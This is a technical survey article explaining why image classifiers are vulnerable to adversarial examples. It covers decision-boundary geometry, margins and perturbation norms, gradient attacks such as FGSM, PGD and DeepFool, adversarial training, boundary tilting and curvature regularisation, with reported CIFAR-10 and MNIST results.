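# How decision boundaries, model architecture and input preprocessing affect adversarial vulnerability

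## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and how vulnerability is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reprint in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to the photograph, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both versions.

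The term "adversarial example" comes from work on deep neural networks by Christian Szegedy and colleagues around 2014, but the practice is older. Researchers were already fooling linear spam filters in 2004 by editing spam e-mails, according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020). Speech recognisers, malware detectors and text classifiers have the same weakness, but most measurements are made on images, where anyone can quickly see whether two inputs look alike.

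### Classifiers, boundaries and margins

Studies of adversarial vulnerability usually use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be treated as a point $x$ in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier is a function $f$ that maps this point to one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the function's parameters, $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the score of the correct label $y$ falls behind the others. Standard training uses only unaltered examples.

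Now blend a picture of a cat gradually into a picture of a dog. At some point the label flips. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, use this kind of interpolation to introduce the decision boundary, which consists of all the points where the classifier's answer changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as

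$$B_{ij} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)\}.$$

The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ affects the label only where they are the two leading classes, since a tie between lower-ranked classes doesn't change the prediction. Trusov and colleagues note that common loss functions do not guarantee how this boundary will form. The loss depends on the scores at the training points, while the boundary's position between those points depends on the form of the function and the training procedure.

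The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. For a correctly classified input it equals the length of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the label:

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls this quantity the robustness of the classifier at $x$. It is easy to confuse with the gap between the two highest scores, which some of the literature also calls the margin. Multiplying every score by ten makes that gap ten times larger without moving the boundary.

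### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. Three are common for images:

- $L_0$ counts how many values differ, whatever the size of each change.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Many tiny changes add up to little, and one big change adds up to a lot.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. It puts no limit on how many values change.

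The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values move by about 0.03 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. If every value moves that far, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly.

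None of these norms quite captures what a person would call a small change. Xu and colleagues report an experiment in which altering a single pixel changed the label of 63.5% of test images, for a CIFAR-10 network with 85.5% clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it labelled correctly). Such a change is small in $L_0$ but can be large in $L_\infty$. A slight rotation changes many pixel values but leaves the picture looking the same. Serban and colleagues regard the choice of metric as an open question.

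Robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within that budget. With a perfect attack, this would be the share of inputs that are classified correctly before the attack and have a margin above $\varepsilon$, so measuring it at several budgets would show how the margins are distributed. Paiton and colleagues measured robust accuracy at a series of budgets for two CIFAR-10 networks of identical design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training (explained below) at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.

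| $L_2$ budget | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.72% |

The attacks covered 100 test images that both networks had classified correctly, and the percentages match clean accuracy multiplied by the share of those images that survived. If they were calculated that way, 54 of the 100 images had a margin above 0.1 under standard training, and 2 had a margin above 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a whole image, changes each pixel value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Adversarial training raised the typical margin to between 0.5 and 1 and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Figures from 100 images are coarse, but the difference between the columns is far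 too large for that to matter.

Measurements based on attacks, including robust accuracy, can only overestimate robustness. A successful attack proves that the decision boundary is at least as close as the perturbed input, but a failed attack may have missed a nearer crossing.

Certification instead gives a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. One method takes the correct class's lead over each rival class, divides it by the lead's Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which the lead can change as the input changes), and uses the smallest result. For deep networks, the known bounds on this constant are often so loose that the guaranteed distance is very small. The exact distance can be calculated in principle, but *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) described Reluplex, an early exact method, as workable only for networks of several hundred nodes; later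 solvers are faster.

### How attacks search for the boundary

An attacker's access to the model affects which adversarial examples they can find. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, so they can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

A black-box attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down and measuring how the scores change. A complete gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network, create adversarial examples for it, and submit them to the target model. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model is likely to fool another. Researchers mostly report white-box results because these come closer to the worst case.

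The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each input value, keeps only the sign of each derivative, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

If the loss were a straight slope within the budget, this would be the best possible $L_\infty$ attack. Where the slope changes along the way, one step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single leap with many short moves:

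1. Start at a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip the result so that it stays within the budget and within the legal range of pixel values.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and perhaps start again from other random points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is good for the networks they tried, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods don't find.

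### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The same paper put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the perturbed inputs. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a new batch of examples and then updates the network on the results. With $k$ attack steps, training takes roughly $k$ times as long.

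If the inner maximum of the loss were computed exactly and were small for every input, no attack within the perturbation budget could succeed. PGD only approximates that maximum, so training with it provides evidence that the network is robust but does not prove it.

Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy was higher when the attacker had no access to the network and had to transfer images made on a copy. With seven-step PGD, it was 64.2% if the copy was an independently trained version of the same network and 86.0% if the copy had only standard training. The "robust accuracy" of one network therefore ranged from 46% to 86%, depending on the attack and the attacker's access. These figures are from 2017, and larger networks have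 since scored well above them.

This spread is why researchers wanted a standard test. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in a fixed sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. Another searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss. The last, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. Each attack runs only on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail.

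Even a good fixed test can miss a weakness specific to one defence. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 were broken soon after the acceptance decision. Those defences had hidden useful gradients from the attacker, an effect called gradient masking, but had not removed the adversarial examples. A convincing evaluation therefore includes an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

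### The system around the network

A deployed classifier seldom receives the raw input. Software first decodes an image file, resizes the picture and normalises its values; Mądry and colleagues, for instance, standardised every CIFAR-10 image before their network received it. If $g$ stands for all this preprocessing, the complete system is

$$f(g(x)).$$

An attacker who supplies files controls the input $x$, but the network receives the preprocessed version, $g(x)$. Serban and colleagues therefore count preprocessing as part of the system under attack.

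The formula separates three places where vulnerability can arise. The boundary $f$ learned in training may pass close to ordinary inputs. The architecture of $f$ and its capacity (how complicated a function it can represent) limit which boundaries training can produce, so a better one may be unavailable or hard to find. The preprocessing step $g$ may enlarge a perturbation, shrink it, or discard the part of the picture that a person relies on. It can also make a model seem less vulnerable than it is. If $g$ rounds its input, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a plain gradient attack stalls even when an adversarial example is a short distance away.

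### How surveys have sorted the causes

Yuan and colleagues divided the proposed explanations for adversarial examples into three groups. The first, "data incompletion", included the idea that adversarial examples are rare inputs that datasets hardly cover, and a result that a robust classifier can need far more data than an ordinary one. The second, "model capability", concerned the form of the function a model computes, and studies disagreed about whether the problem was that models were too linear or too inflexible. The third, "no robust model", contained mathematical results for particular kinds of data, including a proof that on a simple dataset of spheres, a model with even a small error rate must make some errors near correctly classified points.

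Two years later, Xu and colleagues found that different studies had described the decision boundary as too flat, too curved and inflexible. They reported similar disagreement about model complexity. Szegedy's group had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too complex, but linear models turned out to be vulnerable too, and Mądry and colleagues found that extra capacity helped. Xu and colleagues concluded that there was no consensus.

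Serban and colleagues discussed explanations of adversarial examples based on the data manifold, the low-dimensional part of input space where natural examples lie. One explanation is that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, where the network has had no training. A competing explanation is that they lie on the manifold and result from its intricate geometry. A third is that the decision boundary lies close to the manifold but is tilted relative to it, so a short step in an unusual direction crosses the boundary. Serban and colleagues found no good evidence for the off-manifold explanation and noted that detectors based on it had worked poorly.

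Recent work has not settled on one explanation for adversarial examples. Trusov and colleagues attribute them mainly to inadequate learning from sparse, high-dimensional data. They argue that human vision shows that a robust function exists, and that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function. This is a fair reply to the claim that no robust model is possible for natural images, but it does not show whether training on a finite dataset would ever find such a function. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still lists several older, competing explanations, including linearity, boundary tilting, brittleness off the data manifold, and a lack of expressive power that forces each class into one connected region.

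The lists by Yuan, Xu and Serban and their colleagues omit $g$ and include only candidate causes in the data or the model. Several of these seem to contradict each other directly. A boundary can hardly be too flat and too curved in the same direction at the same place, and a network that is too complex should not improve when it grows. Researchers can investigate these contradictions by measurement, for example by tracing the boundary around real images or training one architecture at several sizes.

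## Why even a straight boundary can pass close to the data

Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a boundary can pass close to the data without curving. The margin of a flat boundary has an exact formula, which can be used to check two early explanations of adversarial examples. One attributes them to the number of input dimensions, and the other to the angle at which the boundary meets the data.

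### The margin of a linear classifier

With two classes, a linear classifier computes a single score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per input value and $b$ is a constant. Positive scores give one label and negative scores the other, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where $s(x) = 0$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so the margin is the length of the shortest $\delta$ for which $w \cdot \delta = -s(x)$, which brings the score to zero.

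If the attacker may move an $L_2$ distance $r$, the most effective direction is straight along $w$, which changes the score by $r\|w\|_2$. If they may instead change every value by up to $r$, they should move each one by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each value then contributes $r|w_i|$, and the total is $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Setting each total equal to $|w \cdot x + b|$ gives the two margins:

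$$r_2(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The $L_\infty$ perturbation is the one that the fast gradient sign method produces, so that attack is exact for a linear classifier.

### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that adversarial examples come from models being too linear. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than one step. But if a linear classifier has $n$ weights with an average size of $m$, changing every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves its score by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$.

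Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs, every weight is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and an image has a score of 1. Then $\|w\|_1 = 30.72$, and the $L_\infty$ margin is $1/30.72 \approx 0.033$, or about 8/255. A worst-case perturbation of this size changes the score by only about 0.0003 per input, but all the changes have the same sign and add up to 1. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.02. An image can therefore withstand random noise and still have a tiny margin.

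Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered by an attack with a budget of 0.25. That budget is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but people can still read the altered digits.

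Goodfellow and colleagues then extended the argument to deep networks, many of which use rectified linear units (ReLUs). These pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network is piecewise linear. The same one-step attack gave an error rate of 89.4% on a deep MNIST network. Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of the perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint, models with similar weights should misclassify the same adversarial examples. When the deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear model.

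### Why dimension alone is not the cause

The growth of $\varepsilon m n$ does not necessarily shrink the margin, because the score in the numerator of the margin formula may grow too. Suppose we enlarge the image in the example from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel 49 times, give every copy the original weight, and multiply $b$ by 49. The input now has 150,528 values. The score rises from 1 to 49 and $\|w\|_1$ from 30.72 to about 1,505, so the $L_\infty$ margin is still 0.033.

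Tanay and Griffin (2016) ran a similar test with real digits in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels, added slight noise, and trained one linear support vector machine (SVM) on the original size and another on the enlarged size. A linear SVM finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting them to misclassify 99% of the digits took an $L_2$ perturbation of 4.6 at the original size and 31 at the enlarged size. The perturbation grew by about the same factor as the image width, as it would if pixels were copied, and it was equally visible at both sizes.

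Higher dimension shrinks the margin if the score grows more slowly than the norm of the weights. For a randomly oriented weight vector in $d$ dimensions, with $b = 0$, the $L_2$ margin is typically about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/55 of the image's norm when $d$ is 3,072. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a result of this kind to show how dimension can cause adversarial examples. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes the same effect on a sphere, where nearly all the volume lies close to the equator in high dimensions, and presents it as compatible with the linearity hypothesis.

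Trained weights are not random, however. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero for the noisy half and roughly equal weights for the other half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs. Whether a neural network's gradients grow with its input dimension is a separate question that depends on how its weights are set.

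### How a boundary tilts towards the data

The grey image shows that crossing the learned boundary is an error only if the true class stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* considers the case where the true classes are also separated by a flat boundary. If an input is closer to the learned boundary than to the true one, it has an adversarial example. If the angle between the two boundaries' weight vectors is large, adversarial examples exist even when the learned boundary is farther away, because moving the input towards the learned boundary barely brings it closer to the true one.

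Tanay and Griffin's explanation, boundary tilting, is about an angle of this kind. Their reference point is the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. Its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. The deviation angle, $\delta_c$, is the angle between that vector and the weights of the classifier under study. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, which are a distance $D$ apart, the margin at each mean is

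$$r_2 = \frac{D}{2}\cos\delta_c.$$

The margin is largest when the angle is zero and shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90°. Such a tilt can have surprisingly little effect on accuracy.

In a two-dimensional example, two classes have means at $-1$ and $+1$ on the first axis and at 0 on the second. Each class is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second. A linear classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ uses only the first axis, misclassifies 0.04% of examples, and has a margin of 1 at each mean. Changing the weights to $(1, 10)$ raises the error rate only to 0.08%, because the second coordinate is so small that multiplying it by 10 adds little to the score of a natural example. But $\|w\|_2$ rises to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, so the margin at each mean falls to about 0.1.

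The boundary point nearest the mean $(1, 0)$ is roughly $(0.99, -0.10)$. Moving there from the mean barely changes the first coordinate, which separates the classes, but changes the second by ten standard deviations, much more than it would ever vary in natural examples. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data therefore gives almost no sign that the boundary is so close.

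Tanay and Griffin calculated a more extreme case, in which the variance along the tilting direction was a millionth of the variance across it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the labels of 0.2% of the data. If the data has no variance in a direction, tilting the boundary along it can make the margin arbitrarily small without changing any labels.

### Regularisation and overfitting

A direction with little variance can still help fit difficult training examples. In the two-dimensional case, suppose that a positive training example lies at $(-0.1, 0.02)$. The weights $(1, 0)$ misclassify it with a score of $-0.1$, while $(1, 10)$ classify it correctly with a score of $+0.1$. If its second coordinate was only noise, tilting the boundary to fit it will not help classify new examples, but will reduce the margins of all of them.

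Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, makes this kind of fitting expensive. A soft-margin SVM minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr),$$

where each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Going from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 10)$ multiplies $\|w\|_2^2$ by 101 while the scores at the class means stay the same. With a small $C$, fitting one stray example isn't worth that cost. With a large $C$, it is.

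Tanay and Griffin tested this on their half-noise images by replacing 5% of them with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error rate below 2.5% on new data. A regularised SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the pure-noise ones, and the angle was 87°. The unregularised SVM's adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks. It had maximised the smallest gap between the two training sets, which made the average gap very small.

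On the MNIST 3s and 7s, raising $C$ from $10^{-5}$ to 10 increased the angle from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at $C = 10^{-2}$, so some tilting helped accuracy. As $C$ increased further, training error approached zero while test error rose.

The penalty helps keep the boundary far from the data in pixel space only if it applies to the weights on pixels. Tanay and Griffin also trained SVMs after whitening, a transformation that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. After whitening, a classifier no longer needs larger weights to use low-variance directions, so the penalty doesn't discourage their use. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but its weight vector was at nearly 90° to the line between the class means, and perturbations of around $10^{-18}$ changed its labels. This case is extreme because some of the variance that whitening amplified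 came from rounding errors.

Weight penalties have been less helpful for deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the $L_1$ norm of the first layer's weights in an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no regularisation benefit. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting, and acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise them effectively.

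### Tests on neural networks

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so researchers can check how well a linear approximation describes it. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated exactly where the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses from one piece to the next, and found many crossings. For normally trained networks on one dataset, this line had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradient along this line differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Adversarial training and another robust training method made networks more linear, the opposite of what one would expect if excess linearity caused adversarial vulnerability.

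Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation, but they ruled out only the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example share one linear piece. They did not rule out a weaker version, because a one-step attack can work even when the gradient varies, as long as enough of the small changes to the image keep pushing the score the same way.

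In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran experiments that changed one suspected cause at a time. They attacked each network using the fast gradient sign method with increasing perturbation sizes. They chose this weak attack because a strong one might have hidden the differences between networks.

To test linearity, they trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 200 units and varied the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, and in their slides the authors describe the result as "not conclusive at the accuracy level". The networks' confidence in their answers fell clearly as weight decay increased, but rescaling the scores would also lower confidence without moving the boundary.

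Li and colleagues also suspected that softmax, the usual output layer, contributes to adversarial vulnerability. Softmax forces the class probabilities to add up to 1, so when one falls, another has to rise. When they replaced it with a separate probability for each class, confidence on adversarial examples dropped. The softmax network lost accuracy faster at perturbation budgets below about 0.1, but the other network did worse above that.

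Next they removed both suspected causes by using a final layer that measures the distance to stored patterns. Under strong attacks, these networks kept much more of their accuracy than ordinary ones, and their confidence fell. This result is the least certain because the new layer's response is nearly flat far from its patterns, which could cause gradient masking, and the team did not test for this with a stronger attack.

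Two experiments changed the training set:

- **Hard examples.** The team trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs and discarded every training image that all ten always got wrong. A larger network trained on the rest was more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on clean images. Discarding the same number of images at random served as a control.
- **Number of classes.** Nine MNIST classifiers learned between two and ten digits each. Robustness fell as digits were added, even with the total number of training images held at 10,000.

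The most direct test of geometry compared the robustness of one architecture, ResNet-50, on three image datasets, each with 11 classes, 1,000 training images and 50 test images per class. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to varied photographs, so images of different classes could be closer together than images of the same class. The second used ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, each class was random noise confined to its own band of brightness, about 24 levels wide. ResNet-50 was most robust on the brightness bands and least robust on the editing styles, and making the bands overlap reduced its robustness.

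Li and colleagues concluded that geometry is the more direct cause of adversarial examples and that statistical factors mostly amplify them, especially by raising confidence. The brightness bands fit the margin formula well, because a classifier can average thousands of pixels that all carry the same signal. But the three datasets differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show that the distance between classes is the cause.

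### Whether tilting is always overfitting

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) objected to both explanations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They pointed out that some adversarial examples violate the local linear approximation, and that less linear classifiers had not proved more robust. They accepted that attacks based on linearity work but considered linearity insufficient to explain everything observed in practice.

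"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" disputes the idea that boundaries tilt because of overfitting. The researchers perturbed CIFAR-10 training images towards randomly chosen classes, relabelled them with those classes, and trained a new network on the result. It classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class of new images, which the paper calls non-robust features. Accidental patterns in one training set would not help classify new images. It is also hard to explain why adversarial examples transfer between independently trained models if each model has tilted to fit its own noise.

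This counts against overfitting as the general cause, but tilting does not require overfitting. If the second axis in the two-dimensional example carries a weak real signal, with class means at $-0.01$ and $+0.01$, the weights $(1, 10)$ lower the error rate on new examples from 0.04% to 0.03% and are close to the best possible for accuracy. The margin at each mean is still only 0.11. Tanay and Griffin's classification of adversarial examples has a separate type for tilts that improve accuracy, but they guessed that deep networks suffered from the other kind. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that useful but fragile patterns cause every adversarial example, and they cited boundary tilting among the other possible causes.

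## The measured distance and curvature of neural network boundaries

The exact margin formula works only for flat boundaries, and a neural network's boundary can be curved. Researchers therefore estimate the distance to the boundary by approximating the network with a linear model at one point, moving to where that model's predicted class would change, and repeating.

### How DeepFool estimates the margin

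Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this idea into an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point. With two classes and a single score $s(x)$, each round works as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point, $x_i$.
2. Treat the score as linear and take the shortest step that would bring it to zero:
$$r_i = -\frac{s(x_i)}{\|\nabla s(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x_i).$$
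3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

DeepFool adds the steps together and uses the length of the total as its estimate of the margin. The steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total by 2%.

Suppose the score is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, which makes the boundary a circle of radius 1, and the input is $(3, 0)$. The true margin is 2. At the input the score is 8 and the gradient has length 6, so the first step has length $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The next two steps have lengths 0.53 and 0.13, for a total of 1.99.

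With more than two classes, DeepFool uses a linear approximation to estimate the distance to the boundary with each rival class, then steps towards the closest one. The search is greedy, so it may miss the nearest crossing. Like other attacks, it can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation had an $L_2$ norm equal to 2.3% of the image's. An older optimisation attack by Szegedy's group reached 2.4% but took over 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method needed 12%. Part of that gap arises because the fast gradient sign method is an $L_\infty$ attack, but DeepFool's perturbations were also about three times smaller in $L_\infty$. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, DeepFool needed only 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ norm.

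A coarse estimate of robustness can also mislead. When the CIFAR-10 network was fine-tuned on fast-gradient examples, the fast gradient sign method overestimated the gain in robustness and missed an initial drop that DeepFool detected.

### Why random noise seldom reaches a nearby boundary

An image can lie very close to the decision boundary and still keep its label under random noise much larger than that distance. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how much larger the noise can be. It considers an attacker who looks for the shortest adversarial perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space.

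If the boundary is flat, only the part of a perturbation that points straight at it helps. A random $m$-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a share $m/d$ of the squared length of that direction. The distance to the boundary within the subspace, $r_S$, is therefore longer than the margin $r$ by a factor of about

$$\frac{r_S}{r} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, so the factor is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ with one random direction and $\sqrt{3072/50} \approx 8$ with 50. If an image has a margin of 0.1, a random 50-dimensional subspace typically contains an adversarial perturbation of length about 0.8. Spread evenly over the image, this perturbation changes each pixel value by less than four steps out of 255. An attacker limited to less than 2% of the dimensions can still succeed with a faint perturbation.

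The estimate is rough for a single direction because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, 90% of random directions reach it at a distance between 28 and 880 times the margin. These differences average out as $m$ grows.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule also holds for boundaries that bend only slightly. They measured bending by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For $m = 50$ on CIFAR-10, their proof requires every such ball to have a radius of more than 300 margins. The rule may still hold when this condition is not met.

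They then tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, averaging across 1,000 images for each. Even when the subspace had only a hundredth as many dimensions as the input, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction. The directions did not have to be random. In one demonstration, the perturbation was built only from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

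Fawzi and colleagues took the good fit as a sign that these networks have boundaries with low curvature. They also drew two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looked nearly straight, except where the borders of different classes met. But each slice contained only the direction to the nearest boundary point and one random direction. If the boundary bends sharply in just a few of its thousands of directions, a random slice will probably miss those bends.

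### Principal curvatures and their sign

A plane that contains the perpendicular to the boundary at a point cuts the boundary along a curve, which shows how the boundary bends in one direction. The curvature at that point is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there, so a straight line has zero curvature. Turning the plane about the perpendicular can change the curvature. The principal curvatures are the values along a special set of perpendicular directions, including those of largest and smallest curvature. A boundary point in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,071 principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature.

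Paiton and colleagues define curvature as positive where the boundary curves towards the correctly classified image and negative where it curves away. A sphere centred on the image would have positive curvature in every direction. At the boundary point nearest the image, the radius of any positive curvature must be at least the margin. Otherwise the boundary would come closer to the image than the margin, which is by definition the shortest distance between them.

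### Early evidence that curvature reduces robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied a related quantity, the curvature of the loss. They took a ResNet-18 with standard training, fine-tuned it on DeepFool examples, and compared how quickly the loss gradient changed around 100 test images before and after. They measured the change over a small but finite distance because a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, with no curvature within a piece.

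Before fine-tuning, the loss curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Afterwards, the strong curvatures were much smaller. The attack results were consistent with this change, since a one-step attack should work almost as well as a 20-step attack when the loss is nearly straight. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

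A formula from the same paper gives one reason why curvature could shrink the margin. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, $\|g\|$ the length of its gradient, and $\nu$ its largest curvature. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near the image, the $L_2$ margin is at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

A loss that curves upwards reaches the threshold sooner than a straight one with the same initial slope, so the bound falls as $\nu$ grows. With $c = \|g\| = 1$, it approaches 1 as $\nu$ approaches zero, and is 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.33 when $\nu = 12$. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient and this direction were fairly well aligned before fine-tuning, with an average cosine of 0.43, and closely aligned afterwards, with an average of 0.90.

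This shows only that curvature can matter. To test whether reducing it makes a network more robust, the team trained networks without adversarial examples, using a penalty on the change in the loss gradient between an image and a nearby point. They called this method CURE. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network and measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
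|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

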